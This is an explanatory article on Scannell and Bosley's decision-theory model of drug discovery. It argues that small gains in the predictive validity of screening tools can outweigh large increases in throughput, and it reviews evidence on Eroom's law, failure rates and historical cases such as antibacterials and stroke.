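# Scannell and Bosley's "When Quality Beats Quantity": a decision-theory model of drug discovery

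## The puzzle the paper set out to explain

*When Quality Beats Quantity*, by Jack Scannell and Jim Bosley, is a scientific paper about why new medicines have become so expensive to find. It appeared in the open-access journal *PLoS ONE* on 10 February 2016. Scannell was then at the University of Oxford's Centre for the Advancement of Sustainable Medical Innovation and the Innogen Institute in Edinburgh, and had his own analysis firm. Bosley was a consultant in Pennsylvania. Their mathematical model, called the decision model here, treats drug discovery as a chain of decisions about which candidates to keep. Its main result is that a small gain in how well laboratory and animal tests predict results in patients can be worth more than testing ten, or sometimes even a hundred, times as many candidates. From this, they hypothesized that the most predictive tests had led to good drugs, that research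 on the diseases those drugs treat had then wound down, and that scientists had moved on to diseases with less predictive tests.

### From candidate to approved drug

Drug development consists mostly of eliminating candidates. In the discovery stage, researchers choose something in the body, usually a protein, that they think drives a disease, and search for molecules that act on it. They test large collections of compounds using assays, which are standardised laboratory measurements of, for example, how tightly a compound binds to the protein. Chemists then make variants of the compounds that score well. In preclinical testing, researchers test the remaining compounds in cell cultures and animals for toxicity and for some sign that they work as intended. If the company still finds the results promising, it applies to the regulator, which in the United States is the Food and Drug Administration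 (FDA), for permission to test the candidate in people.

Clinical trials then run in three phases. Phase I checks the drug's safety at various doses, usually in healthy volunteers, phase II tests it in people who have the disease, and phase III measures how well it works in an even larger group. *Exploring regulatory flexibility to create novel incentives to optimize drug discovery* puts the usual size of phase I at 20 to 80 people and of phase II at 100 to 300. Phase III has no set size because the smaller the benefit a company expects over a placebo, the more patients it needs to tell that benefit from chance, as the US Congressional Budget Office's *Research and Development in the Pharmaceutical Industry* explains. The company then files for approval, and FDA reviewers decide based on the evidence for safety and efficacy.

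So the cost of each surviving candidate climbs. A compound in a screening assay takes up one small well on a plastic plate. A phase III trial takes a crowd of patients, the staff to treat and follow them, and often years. The Budget Office's averages show how the bill builds up for every 100 candidates that enter trials, of which only about 12 win approval:

| Stage | Candidates entering | Average spending on each | Total |
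|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 100 | $28 million | $2.8 billion |
| Phase II | about 60 | $65 million | $3.9 billion |
| Phase III | just over 20 | $282 million | about $5.9 billion |

The totals come to about $12.6 billion, or a little over $1 billion of trial spending for each of the 12 approved drugs. This is close to the $1,065 million that the Congressional Budget Office reports. The approved drug's own three phases account for about $375 million of that, and the other $690 million was spent on candidates that failed or companies set aside. Laboratory and animal work adds another $474 million per approved drug, much of it also spent on compounds that never reached the market.

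The dollar amounts are less certain than they look. They rest on confidential data from ten large firms, and estimates of the total cost per drug from other samples of companies are about half as high or lower. The failure rate is better established, since recent estimates of the share of drug candidates entering trials that win approval all fall between 10 and 14 percent. A company that could identify the other 88 percent or so beforehand would save most of its trial budget. A candidate that fails in phase III has cost more than ten times as much to test in people as one that fails in phase I.

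Spotting the losers early is the job of what the rest of this account calls decision tools. A decision tool is anything that scores drug candidates before the final test in patients: an assay, an animal model, a computer prediction, a committee's judgement. (Scannell and Bosley write "predictive model".)

### Better tools, dearer drugs

Scannell and Bosley open by listing how much the tools of drug discovery had improved by the obvious measures. Combinatorial chemistry, a way of making many related molecules in parallel, raised the number of drug-like molecules one chemist could make in a year perhaps 800-fold through the 1980s and 1990s. DNA sequencing, which helps researchers find new proteins to target, became over a billion times faster after the 1970s. Working out a protein's three-dimensional shape by X-ray crystallography came to take at least a thousand times fewer hours of labour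 than it had fifty years before. High-throughput screening, in which machines run an assay on very large collections of compounds, cut the cost of testing a collection against a protein tenfold from the mid-1990s.

Over the same decades, the industry's output per dollar fell roughly a hundredfold. Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs that the FDA approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research and development (R&D) halved about every nine years. This trend is called Eroom's law. "Eroom" is "Moore" spelled backwards, after Moore's law, the long exponential improvement in computer chips.

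The number of approvals did not fall. Scannell notes in a later essay, *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, that approvals fluctuated between 20 and 30 a year until about 2010 (they have risen since), while spending kept growing. Scannell also acknowledges that the measure is crude. The requirements for FDA approval have changed since the 1960s, and the count gives a marginal cancer drug the same weight as a vaccine that ends a pandemic. Still, a hundredfold change is hard to explain by measurement error alone, and financial returns on the industry's R&D have also fallen since around 2000.

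Scannell had coined the name in 2012, in a review with Blanckley, Boldon and Warrington, *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*. That review proposed four main causes:

- The "better than the Beatles" problem. Imagine that every new pop song had to beat the Beatles, that the whole Beatles catalogue was free, and that nobody ever tired of it. New drugs compete with old ones on similar terms, because an old drug loses its patent and becomes cheap without becoming any less effective.
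- The "cautious regulator" problem. Regulators tighten the rules after each safety scandal and seldom loosen them again.
- The "throw money at it" tendency. Companies add staff and projects in the hope of getting ahead of rivals, and the spending outruns the results.
- The "basic research–brute force" bias. The industry overrated how much molecular biology and mass screening would improve a candidate's odds in trials. The 2016 paper grows most directly out of this one.

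Part of the answer to the puzzle is that the gains came in the early stages of the process, which cost less than the later ones. American companies spent $116 billion on pharmaceutical R&D in 2022, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *How Changes to Funding for the NIH and Changes in the FDA's Review Times...* (2025), and about two-thirds of it went on trials and related development work. If everything before phase I had become free, companies would have saved only the remaining third. That helps to explain why costs did not fall a hundredfold, but not why they rose. People also expected the new tools to do more than make screening cheaper. A wider search, guided by better biology, should have sent better candidates into trials, and fewer of them should have failed.

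Scannell and Bosley say that drug candidates now fail in trials more often than in the 1970s, and the best long series supports them. *Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026) combined 25 publications on the share of candidates that enter phase I and never win approval. The average was 90 percent in the 1960s, 81 percent in the 1970s, 80 percent in the 1980s, 88 percent in the 1990s, and 91 percent in both the 2000s and the 2010s. A comparison that starts in the 1970s therefore starts near the low point. Over the whole period, failure rates did not worsen steadily, unlike the R&D productivity that Eroom's law describes.

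The early numbers are also weak, because they come mostly from company surveys, often of fewer than 100 candidates. Several of the researchers who wrote the synthesis work for groups that oppose animal testing or develop alternatives to it, though they registered their method in advance. The Congressional Budget Office cites a study in which success rates fell from above 20 percent for drugs of the 1980s and 1990s to under 12 percent, but it also notes other evidence of no decline.

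Even at face value, the rise in failures is too small to explain Eroom's law alone. If 19 of every 100 candidates entering trials succeeded in the 1970s and 9 in the 2000s, the number needed per approval rose from about five to about eleven. At the same spending per candidate, that would roughly double the cost of an approval. Eroom's law implies roughly a tenfold rise over those three decades, so the rest must come from spending more on each candidate, in trials or before them. It is still puzzling that decades of better tools did not improve the odds of success in trials.

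Scannell called the contrast "a nasty puzzle" in a University of Oxford press release that Medical Xpress ran as *Drug development crisis linked to bad technology choices, experts argue* (2016). Scannell and Bosley argue that either powerful headwinds outweighed the gains, many of the gains were illusory, or both were partly true. If the new tools alone had made drug R&D just ten times more efficient, something else must have made it a thousand times less efficient to leave it a hundred times worse off. Stricter regulators and competition from cheap old drugs are real headwinds, but it is hard to attribute a thousandfold loss to them. Alternatively, a machine that tests compounds ten times more cheaply may bring no meaningful gain if the test has little to do with what happens in a patient.

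### Correlation, validity and reliability

Scannell and Bosley use the correlation coefficient to measure how closely a test's results track what happens in patients. The coefficient describes how closely two quantities move together, on a scale from –1 to 1. For example, Karl Pearson, the statistician after whom the standard coefficient is named, found a correlation of about 0.5 between the heights of English fathers and sons. A correlation of 1 would mean that you could predict a son's height exactly from his father's, while 0 would mean that the father's height didn't help you predict it. A negative correlation would mean that taller fathers tend to have shorter sons. At 0.5, tall fathers tend to have tall sons, but there are plenty of exceptions. If a father is 10 centimetres taller than average, his son will be, on average, about 5 centimetres taller than average.

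If the heights of fathers and sons follow the usual bell curve and have a correlation of 0.5, the taller of two randomly chosen fathers has the taller son about two times in three. At a correlation of 0.6, this rises to about seven times in ten. In the decision model, a change this small can outweigh a tenfold increase in testing.

In drug discovery, each candidate has a score from a decision tool and a clinical utility, which is how well it would work in patients, counting safety, efficacy and convenience. The tool's predictive validity is the correlation between the two across all the candidates. It is high when the tool ranks candidates in nearly the same order as their results in patients would. The score can also be compared with another later, more definitive measure, such as a large trial or the regulator's decision.

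Reliability, unlike predictive validity, is the degree to which repeated measurements with the same tool agree with each other. Suppose a coach picks a marathon team by shoe size. The method is highly reliable, because measurements of the runners' feet on Monday and Friday will match almost perfectly. But it is useless, because shoe size barely predicts who finishes first among trained runners. Repeating measurements can fix an unreliable test, since random errors average out, but it cannot make a test measure something else. Scannell and Bosley define predictive validity for very large samples, so that noise which more data would remove does not count against a tool.

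(The textbook example of a reliable but invalid instrument, a bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too heavy, does not work here. That scale still puts everyone in the right order, so its correlation with true weight is perfect.)

A drug company might rely on an animal test that gives the same answer in every laboratory but predicts results in patients poorly, because it ranks compounds by how much they help mice with a condition that only resembles the human one. This problem is hard to detect. To measure a tool's predictive validity directly, the company would have to give patients a large sample of its candidates, including the ones it rejected, so in practice it checks each stage against the next. The scores from a screening assay may agree well with the animal results that follow, which makes the discovery team look successful. But if the scores have almost no correlation with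 results in patients, the team has done almost nothing to raise the share of good drugs among the candidates it passes on, however many molecules it screened.

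## How the decision model works and what it shows

In the decision model, each candidate has a score on a decision tool, Y, and a clinical utility, R, both measured in standard deviations above or below the average candidate. A candidate with a Y of 2 has scored better than about 98 percent of the rest. The tool's predictive validity is ρ, the correlation between Y and R. Scannell and Bosley assume that Y and R are jointly normal, which means that each follows a bell curve and that ρ alone determines how closely they are related.

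The model then applies two thresholds to the candidates. The company moves candidates that score at least y_t to the next stage and drops the rest. A candidate is truly good if its clinical utility is at least r_t, whether or not the company picked it. When regulators ask for more, or the existing drugs for a disease improve, r_t goes up and the base rate (the share of starting candidates that would succeed in patients) goes down.

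The positive predictive value, or PPV, is the share of selected candidates that are truly good. The true positive rate, or TPR, is the share of truly good candidates that the tool selects:

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{P(Y \ge y_t \text{ and } R \ge r_t)}{P(Y \ge y_t)} \qquad \text{TPR} = \frac{P(Y \ge y_t \text{ and } R \ge r_t)}{P(R \ge r_t)}$$

Whoever pays for the trials cares most about PPV. A low true positive rate is harder to notice, because nobody hears about the good drugs a company rejected.

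Scannell and Bosley use old mathematics and claim novelty only for the application. *Taylor-Russell and the Thomas-Owen-Gunst multivariate extension* gives the same PPV formula for a problem that Taylor and Russell posed in 1939, which was to predict what share of new hires will perform well if an employer hires the applicants with the best test scores.

The threshold y_t represents throughput as well as strictness. In a talk called *Predictive validity in drug discovery*, Scannell explains that to get a candidate from the best 10 percent you have to test about ten, and to get one from the best 0.1 percent you have to test about a thousand. So a company can use a strict threshold only if it can test many candidates. Faster machines improve the quality of the selected candidates by letting the company raise the threshold. If it tests more candidates at the same threshold, it gets more of the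 same quality.

### A worked example

Suppose that 1 candidate in 1,000 is good and that a company tests 10,000 for each one it takes forward. These numbers come from *Predictive validity in drug discovery*, a 2022 follow-up by Scannell, Bosley and colleagues. The top thousandth of a bell curve starts 3.09 standard deviations above the average, so r_t is 3.09. The top ten-thousandth starts at 3.72, so y_t is 3.72. Candidates above y_t have an average score of 3.96.

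What does such a score imply for patients? Among candidates with the same score y, clinical utility follows a bell curve of its own, with mean ρy and variance 1 − ρ². The mean works as it did with the heights of fathers and sons. The chance that a candidate with score y is truly good is therefore

$$P(R \ge r_t \mid Y = y) = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{r_t - \rho y}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the share of the bell curve that lies below z.

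Take a tool with ρ = 0.4. A score of 3.96 gives an expected clinical utility of 0.4 × 3.96 = 1.58, with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.16) = 0.92. To count as good, the candidate has to reach 3.09, which is 1.51 above its own expected value, or 1.64 of those standard deviations. About 5 percent of a bell curve lies that far out, so the PPV is about 5 percent. (Strictly, one should average over all the scores above y_t instead of using the average score, but this hardly changes the answer.)

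The first column below repeats this calculation. The others change either the tool or the throughput.

| | ρ = 0.4, top 1 in 10,000 | ρ = 0.5, top 1 in 10,000 | ρ = 0.4, top 1 in 100,000 | ρ = 0.4, top 1 in 400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of selected candidates | 3.96 | 3.96 | 4.48 | 4.76 |
| Expected clinical utility | 1.58 | 1.98 | 1.79 | 1.90 |
| Distance to r_t, in standard deviations | 1.64 | 1.28 | 1.42 | 1.29 |
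| PPV | 5% | 10% | 8% | 10% |
| Candidates tested per good one selected | 200,000 | 100,000 | 1.3 million | 4 million |

Raising ρ from 0.4 to 0.5 doubles the PPV. With ρ still at 0.4, testing ten times as many candidates raises the PPV to only 8 percent, and reaching 10 percent takes about forty times as many.

This happens because the tail of the bell curve thins out so quickly. Running ten times as many tests raises the average score of the selected candidates by only about half a standard deviation, from 3.96 to 4.48. At ρ = 0.4, less than half of that gain carries over to patients, so expected clinical utility rises by 0.21. Adding 0.1 to ρ instead raises it by a tenth of the original 3.96, or 0.40.

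The bottom row shows that a stricter threshold also makes the company test far more candidates for each good one it finds, because it raises PPV by discarding more candidates of every kind, including good ones. The better tool raises PPV while reducing the number of candidates the company has to test.

When the tool is weaker, improving its predictive validity helps even more relative to increasing throughput. Raising validity from 0.3 to 0.4 increases the PPV from 2.3 to 5.1 percent. Increasing throughput a hundredfold while validity stays at 0.3 raises the PPV to just under 5.1 percent.

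### Where throughput pays

The rule has limits, and Scannell and Bosley's own charts show them. When ρ is very low, throughput does almost nothing. With the same base rate and ρ = 0.1, the best of 10,000 candidates has about a 0.34 percent chance of being good. Testing ten million instead raises this to about 0.52 percent, while raising ρ to 0.2 and still testing only 10,000 gives about 1 percent. (Scannell and colleagues use this to explain why mass screening for antibacterial drugs failed in the 1990s.)

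Increasing throughput helps more in the opposite case, where the tool is already accurate and good candidates are very rare. Suppose the tool has a ρ of 0.8 and only 1 candidate in 100,000 is good. Selecting the top 1 in 10,000 gives a PPV of about 4 percent. Improving the tool to 0.9 raises that to about 7 percent, while testing ten times as many candidates raises it to about 14 percent. At the original threshold, ten times as many candidates are selected as there are good ones, so even a perfect tool could not push the PPV above 10 percent. Testing more candidates raises that limit because it allows a stricter threshold.

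Chemists searching very large virtual libraries seem to be seeing something like this. In docking, a computer program estimates how well each molecule in a library would fit a protein, and chemists then make and test a few of the best. *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* compares a search of 2.6 billion molecules with one of 7 million against the same protein. The larger search led to more potent molecules, and a higher share of its best-scoring molecules bound to the protein. The comparison is weak because the researchers tested only 34 molecules from the smaller search, but *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP* cites other comparisons in which the larger search also did better.

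This fits the decision model, but the later measure here is binding in the laboratory, which may correlate poorly with what happens in patients.

### Several tools in a row

Real companies use a chain of tools. If A candidates in the starting set would win approval and U would not, each step multiplies the ratio of good to bad by the true positive rate over the false positive rate (FPR), which is the share of bad candidates that the tool lets through:

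$$\frac{\text{good}}{\text{bad}} = \frac{A}{U} \times \frac{\text{TPR}_1}{\text{FPR}_1} \times \frac{\text{TPR}_2}{\text{FPR}_2} \times \frac{\text{TPR}_3}{\text{FPR}_3}$$

In the worked example, the starting ratio of good to bad candidates is 1 to 999. The tool with ρ = 0.4 passes about 0.51 percent of the good candidates and 0.0095 percent of the bad ones. This improves the ratio about 54-fold, to roughly 1 to 19, which again gives a PPV of 5 percent.

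The pass rates at each step apply only to the candidates that reach it. If the second tool measures much the same thing as the first, it will pass the remaining good and bad candidates at nearly the same rate, and the ratio of good to bad will hardly change.

Scannell and Bosley calculated results for chains of tools in which a tenth of the starting candidates are good and each tool's threshold is set at the top tenth of the starting set. Within a chain, the tools all have the same correlation with each other and with patients. With one tool at a correlation of 0.9, 14 candidates must be screened for each true positive. With two tools at 0.7 the number is 33, and with three at 0.6 it is 70. The single tool also has the highest PPV of the three options. It passes about 71 percent of the good candidates, while the chain of three passes about 14 percent, because each extra step rejects some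 good ones.

(The number screened per true positive is 1/(TPR × base rate). The definition printed in Scannell and Bosley's glossary multiplies by the base rate where it should divide. For the tool at 0.9 this would mean screening 0.14 candidates to find a good one, so the slip looks like a printing error. The published results agree with the correct formula.)

In these chains, a lower ρ means the tools both predict patients less well and agree with each other less. Scannell and Bosley separated the two effects in another analysis by holding the first tool's correlation with patients at 0.5 and varying the second tool. For a given validity, a second tool raises PPV more if it agrees less with the first. It also makes the search longer, because few candidates do well on unrelated tests. The higher PPV is why it helps to combine tests of toxicity, absorption and efficacy.

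Adding a second tool can even lower the PPV. Suppose the first tool has a correlation of 0.5 with results in patients, and the second has a correlation of 0.8 with the first tool but only 0.2 with results in patients. With the same top-tenth thresholds as before, the PPV is about 32 percent using the first tool alone and about 27 percent if candidates have to pass both.

This can happen when two tests use the same strain of mice and agree mostly because both pick up biology peculiar to those mice. If two compounds score the same on the first test, the one that scores higher on the second probably owes more of its score to that biology and less to anything that would help a patient. The reversal happens when the second tool's correlation with patients is lower than the product of the other two correlations, which here is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. A research team that validates a new assay by showing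 that it agrees with an old one could easily run into this problem.

### The bell curve and the early stages

The scores themselves don't need to be normally distributed, because a threshold uses only the order of the candidates. The same ones would pass if you took the logarithm of every score. But joint normality implies that the relationship between score and utility in most candidates also holds at the extremes. The worked example relies on candidates almost four standard deviations from the mean, where hardly anyone has data from patients. If the highest scores in a screen came mostly from faults in the assay, testing more compounds would turn up more faults, and throughput would be worth even less than the decision model implies. Throughput would be worth more than the model implies if the tool were most accurate for outstanding candidates.

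Scannell and Bosley repeated the analysis with other distributions in a supplementary file and described the results as "sometimes identical, often similar, but sometimes predictably different". In 2022 they and their colleagues again said that the message held across a wide range of conditions. This is some reassurance about the mathematics, but it doesn't show which distribution real candidates follow.

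The restriction to early stages matters more in practice. The published numbers are based on the assumption that at most a tenth of candidates are good and at most a tenth pass, so Scannell and colleagues say that the results apply to discovery and preclinical work, and less from phase I onwards. About 12 percent of the candidates that enter trials win approval, which puts clinical development just outside the range.

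In an example from Mellnik and Scannell (2025), *Tripartite models for estimating the value of drug candidates and decision tools*, the threshold is lenient, and improving an already good test adds little. They treat success as a matter of degree and estimate how likely a drug that passes a trial is to earn a positive return. Raising ρ from 0.1 to 0.2 increases that probability by 18 percent in relative terms, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 increases it by only 1.5 percent. Their trial passes 39 percent of candidates, though only about 2 percent would earn a positive return, so even a perfect test would leave the probability at about 6 percent, and a fairly good one already gets close. In the worked example above, with its threshold of 1 in 10,000, going from 0.8 to 0.9 still raises the PPV from about 55 to 84 percent.

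Mellnik and Scannell also find that weak late-stage tools limit the benefit of improving early ones, although the effect in their four-stage example is small. Raising the first tool's validity from 0.2 to 0.4 increases the final probability by 8.6 percent if a later tool is excellent and by 7.6 percent if it is nearly useless.

### What a better tool costs

The biggest gap in the decision model is that it shows the value of raising ρ by 0.1 but not the cost of doing so. In the worked example, a company should be willing to pay up to forty times as much per candidate for the tool with a ρ of 0.5, because it replaces 400,000 tests with 10,000. But somebody has to invent that tool first. If a company can get ten times the throughput by buying one new machine, while raising ρ by 0.1 takes ten years of research that may fail, buying the machine could be the right decision.

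The number of extra tests needed to improve predictive validity is easy to calculate when the improvement comes from reducing random noise. The 2016 definition of predictive validity excludes this noise, but Scannell and colleagues included it in 2022 because it affects the results a company has to decide whether to trust. If a tool would correlate 0.5 with outcomes in patients without noise, and repeat measurements with it correlate 0.64 with each other, noise reduces its validity to 0.5 × √0.64 = 0.4. Measuring every candidate four times and averaging the results raises validity to about 0.47, which increases the PPV in the worked example from 5 to about 8 percent. Using the same number of tests to measure four times as many candidates once each gives a PPV of a little under 7 percent, so even in this case improving quality helps slightly more than increasing quantity.

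Agreement of 0.64 is not unusually poor. *PDO Drug Screening Data for Evaluating and Training AI Drug Response Prediction* (2026) compares three studies that tested drugs on organoids, which are miniature tumours grown from patients' cells. Where two studies had run the same experiment, their results correlated at 0.65, 0.55 or 0.37, depending on the pair. Some of that disagreement comes from differences in method between the studies, so repeating one laboratory's test would not remove it.

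Repetition does not help if a tool falls short because it captures the wrong biology, and there is no comparable way to work out what a given improvement would take. It is hard even to tell whether the tool has improved. By the standard formula, it would take about 500 candidates with known results in patients to have a good chance of telling a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.4. Scannell says that as a working biologist he would have seen no real difference between a graph with a correlation of 0.6 and one with 0.7.

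Scannell and Bosley argue that throughput gets the investment anyway because it is easy to count. A manager can report that a laboratory now tests ten times as many compounds, or tests them at a tenth of the cost, but the validity of a new animal test is "an educated guess at best". They suspect that experienced scientists often have a fair idea of which tools are better but give it too little weight against cost, convenience and fashion. They advise trusting that judgement more, even if it means screening a tenth as many candidates.

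The usual measures of success also fail to capture the quality of a company's tools. Companies track the share of candidates that move from each stage to the next. In the discussion after Scannell's talk, Bosley pointed out that this share includes both good drugs rightly kept and bad drugs wrongly kept, and that firms promote people based on it. Mellnik and Scannell describe the same problem in finance, where the standard way to value a drug in development multiplies its expected revenue by these progression rates. Two companies with identical rates therefore get identical valuations, even if one has much better tools. Scannell and colleagues add that a company can patent a molecule, but much of the benefit of a better tool goes to the company's rivals.

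Some researchers have started to estimate what better predictive tools are worth. Scannell and colleagues value small gains in validity at tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars per candidate entering phase I. *DrugGym*, a simulation of drug discovery programmes, estimates the savings from each calculation that a predictive tool performs. With a budget for making 200 molecules, simulated programmes succeeded 7 percent of the time without such scoring, and 73 percent when they scored 20 molecules for every one they tested. Scoring is cheap, but the simulation's scores are designed to correlate with the true values. Neither estimate includes the cost of inventing a better tool.

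Companies could plausibly have underinvested in validity because throughput is easy to count, but this does not establish that they did. They would also have invested in throughput if they had understood the value of better tools but nobody knew how to make them.

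## Did predictive validity fall, and did reproducibility fall with it?

In the worked example, a fall in predictive validity from 0.5 to 0.4 would cancel a fortyfold gain in throughput. The mathematics cannot show whether validity actually fell, and nobody measured the validity of the tools that drug companies used in 1960 or in 2010. Scannell and Bosley present the decline as a hypothesis, and the evidence for it is indirect.

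### How good tools could retire themselves

Researchers had laboratory and animal tests of stomach acid secretion that predicted results in patients well, and used them to find two classes of safe and effective ulcer drugs, the H2 receptor antagonists and the proton pump inhibitors. The patents on these drugs then expired. Generic copies often end up costing about a tenth of the branded price, according to Scannell, so a company with a slightly better ulcer drug would struggle to sell it. The industry therefore has little use for the acid tests, even though they are as predictive as ever.

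A tool that predicts badly can stay in use for decades. It doesn't lead to a cure, so the disease remains worth working on, and researchers keep using the tool because they have nothing better. Scannell and colleagues cite cancer cell lines as an example. From 1955, the US National Cancer Institute screened compounds on two lines of mouse leukaemia cells, and from 1985 on 60 lines of human cancer cells. The resulting drugs cured some rare cancers, such as childhood leukaemias, but did little for most patients with advanced tumours. Scannell and colleagues also class mice with amyloid deposits as a bad model of moderate to advanced Alzheimer's.

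If good tools keep dropping out and bad ones stay, the average validity of the tools in use falls, even if no single tool gets worse.

Scannell and Bosley suspect that the industry also gave up some validity by choice when it moved to fast, cheap screens on isolated proteins. In the mid-twentieth century, doctors often tried new compounds on patients early. They tested few compounds, and their experiments were often poorly designed, but they observed how sick people responded, which is what every other tool is meant to predict. Scannell notes that such treatment of patients would horrify people today. Some of the validity may therefore have been lost because ethical standards improved.

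### Low-hanging fruit

The obvious alternative explanation is that earlier researchers picked the low-hanging fruit, leaving drugs that are harder to find. Scannell and Bosley object that people who say this rarely specify what the fruit is and underestimate how hard the earlier discoveries were. The argument is also nearly circular, because the only evidence that the remaining drugs are harder to find is that research has become expensive, which is what the argument is supposed to explain.

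Scannell and Bosley's own account can be circular in the same way. If the acid tests count as good because they led to good drugs, and the Alzheimer's mice count as bad because they haven't, then "good tools find good drugs" is true by definition. Scannell and Bosley come close to accepting that their account resembles the "low-hanging fruit" explanation when they describe predictive tools as possibly "an important kind of fruit".

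The solution is to judge a tool by something other than its track record, which is possible for cancer cell lines. The older cancer drugs kill dividing cells. Some blood cancers double in size every one to four days, while some colon cancers take ten weeks or more, and researchers have known since the 1960s that this difference predicts how well such drugs work. Someone could have guessed from the growth rates alone that short experiments on fast-growing cells would find drugs for fast-growing cancers. But testing the hypothesis properly would require judging a fair sample of tools from each decade this way, without knowing which ones had led to drugs. Scannell and colleagues call for retrospective studies of roughly this sort, but have not done one on that scale.

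The decision model also offers a rival explanation in which validity stays the same. As treatments improve, a new drug has to be better to count as good, so the base rate of good candidates falls. Suppose that rate in the worked example drops from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. With the same throughput and the same tool, at a validity of 0.4, the PPV falls from 5 percent to about 1 percent. To the company, it would look as if its tests had stopped working. Generics made up about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 and now make up over 90 percent, and in his later essay Scannell calls this growing stock of cheap, effective drugs arguably the most important cause of the decline. In the exhaustion hypothesis, the same cheap generics make the good tools redundant, so the two effects are hard to separate.

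Other causes raise costs without making the tools worse. Kannt and Wieland (2016), in *Managing risks in drug discovery*, give the example of diabetes drugs, for which the FDA has asked for long cardiovascular safety trials since 2008. They also blame frequent reorganisations and experiments that companies do out of habit.

Falling validity also can't explain the whole rise in costs. It could explain the lower odds of success in trials since the 1970s, but not the much larger increase in what companies spend on each candidate.

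### Bacteria, hepatitis C and stroke

Antibacterial drugs are the best historical case for the hypothesis. Around 1930 the German bacteriologist Gerhard Domagk was testing dyes, probably no more than several hundred, on bacterial cultures and infected mice. In 1932 he found one that protected the mice. It did nothing to bacteria in a dish, because the body has to convert it into its active form. That work led to Prontosil, the first of the sulfa drugs. By 1995 companies had switched to screening compounds against single bacterial proteins. GlaxoSmithKline ran 67 such screens, each with up to 500,000 compounds, and got five leads but no broad-spectrum candidate worth taking into trials. Across the industry, 34 companies ran more than 125 screens and found no credible candidate.

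Scannell and colleagues show that the decision model would predict this if Domagk's mice were a much better tool. With a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the best of 200 compounds has roughly a 10 percent chance of being good if the tool's validity is 0.8. The best of ten million has about a 2 percent chance if the validity is 0.2. But they chose 0.8 and 0.2 as illustrations, and nobody has measured either.

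Scannell and colleagues have a biological reason to think the gap was large. Bacteria have barriers that keep compounds out and pumps that expel them, and an isolated protein has neither. A dye that cured a mouse had already got into the bacteria. One objection is that the later companies wanted drugs against many kinds of bacteria at once, which is harder. Scannell and colleagues reply that the industry found plenty of such drugs between the 1940s and the 1960s with tools that Domagk would have recognised. But those drugs also came first, so they may have been the easiest to find. And Domagk is famous because his search worked, so comparing him with a whole industry's failures is biased in favour of the older method.

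Hepatitis C is harder to explain as low-hanging fruit. Scientists isolated the virus in 1989 but could hardly grow it in cell culture, so they had no good way to test drugs against it. Ten years later, Lohmann and colleagues created replicons, cut-down versions of the viral genome that copy themselves inside a line of liver cells. Researchers could add a gene that makes the cells glow while the replicon is copying itself. Replicons left out part of the virus, but they gave a strong, repeatable signal and kept the machinery that drugs needed to attack. Chemists used them to optimise all of the first classes of drugs that act directly on the virus, and treatment went from a harsh and often ineffective course of interferon to a quick cure. This is good evidence that a better tool can open up a field, but only weak evidence about whether tools in general were getting worse.

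Stroke researchers kept using poor animal models for years. A 2007 review counted at least 883 candidate drugs that had shown some benefit in animals. Doctors had tried 97 of them in people, and only aspirin and the clot-dissolving drug tPA clearly worked. For one of the failures, tirilazad, the typical animal received the drug 10 minutes after the stroke began, and the typical patient after 5 hours. White matter also makes up about half of the human brain but less than a tenth of a rat's. Rodent models did have a domain of validity, but most of the trials fell outside it. In well-conducted mouse studies, tPA works within about 3 hours of a stroke, which is somewhat predictive of the window of about 4.5 hours in patients.

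Antibacterials are the only one of the three cases in which an industry replaced a better tool with a worse one. Scannell and colleagues also cite a broader analysis by Shih, Zhang and Aronov (2018), which sorted about 10,000 drugs by how they work and which disease they treat. Every proton pump inhibitor for duodenal ulcers and every VEGF inhibitor for kidney cancer succeeded. Every NMDA receptor antagonist failed in cerebrovascular disease, which includes stroke. Cancer drugs overall rarely succeeded.

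The pattern fits the hypothesis, but success rates are a poor measure of a tool's validity. Once the first proton pump inhibitor has worked in patients, the company developing the second no longer relies on its animal tests. Kidney cancer also shows that near-certain success is possible in a field with notoriously poor tools.

### Genetic evidence and the rise in approvals

Human genetics allows a cleaner test of whether better evidence leads to more successful drugs. In 2003 scientists found that some people with very high cholesterol have an overactive version of a gene called PCSK9. They later found that people with a broken copy have very low cholesterol and are protected against heart disease. Companies developed antibodies that block the protein, and regulators approved them in 2015.

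Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, looked for genetic support across 29,476 pairs of a drug target and a disease. Among pairs that entered trials, those with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to lead to an approved drug. For evidence from inherited single-gene diseases, the ratio was 3.7. Kostiuk, Igumnov and colleagues (2026), in *ct-validation*, reran the analysis in October 2026 and again got about 2.6 with the same commercial trial data, and 2.9 with a curated public database. When they pooled several public registries, the ratio fell to about 1.5. Part of the drop arises because 36 percent of the pairs in the pooled data counted as successes instead of 14 percent, which leaves less room for a large ratio. *The Human Pleiotropic Map of GWAS Associations and Therapeutic Implications* (2026), which excludes cancer,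 reports a ratio of 2.76.

Researchers discovered most of this genetic support after the drug programmes had begun, so the evidence may have followed from the drugs' success. *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?* (King, Davis and Degner, 2019) found that older genetic evidence did predict later approvals for single-gene diseases. This result avoids the circularity described above, because the evidence existed before anyone knew which drugs would work. But the study compares drug programmes with each other, so it doesn't show whether the average programme in 2010 had worse evidence behind it than the average one in 1960.

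Scannell and Bosley also use genetics to explain why the decline stopped. Kannt and Wieland report that the FDA approved an average of 22 new drugs a year from 2006 to 2010 and 36 a year from 2011 to 2015. Scannell and Bosley think genetic tests made it easier to match a laboratory test to the right patients, especially in rare diseases and some subtypes of cancer. Ringel and colleagues (2020) made a similar argument, and added that managers had become more interested in finding out whether a drug works than in moving it to the next stage.

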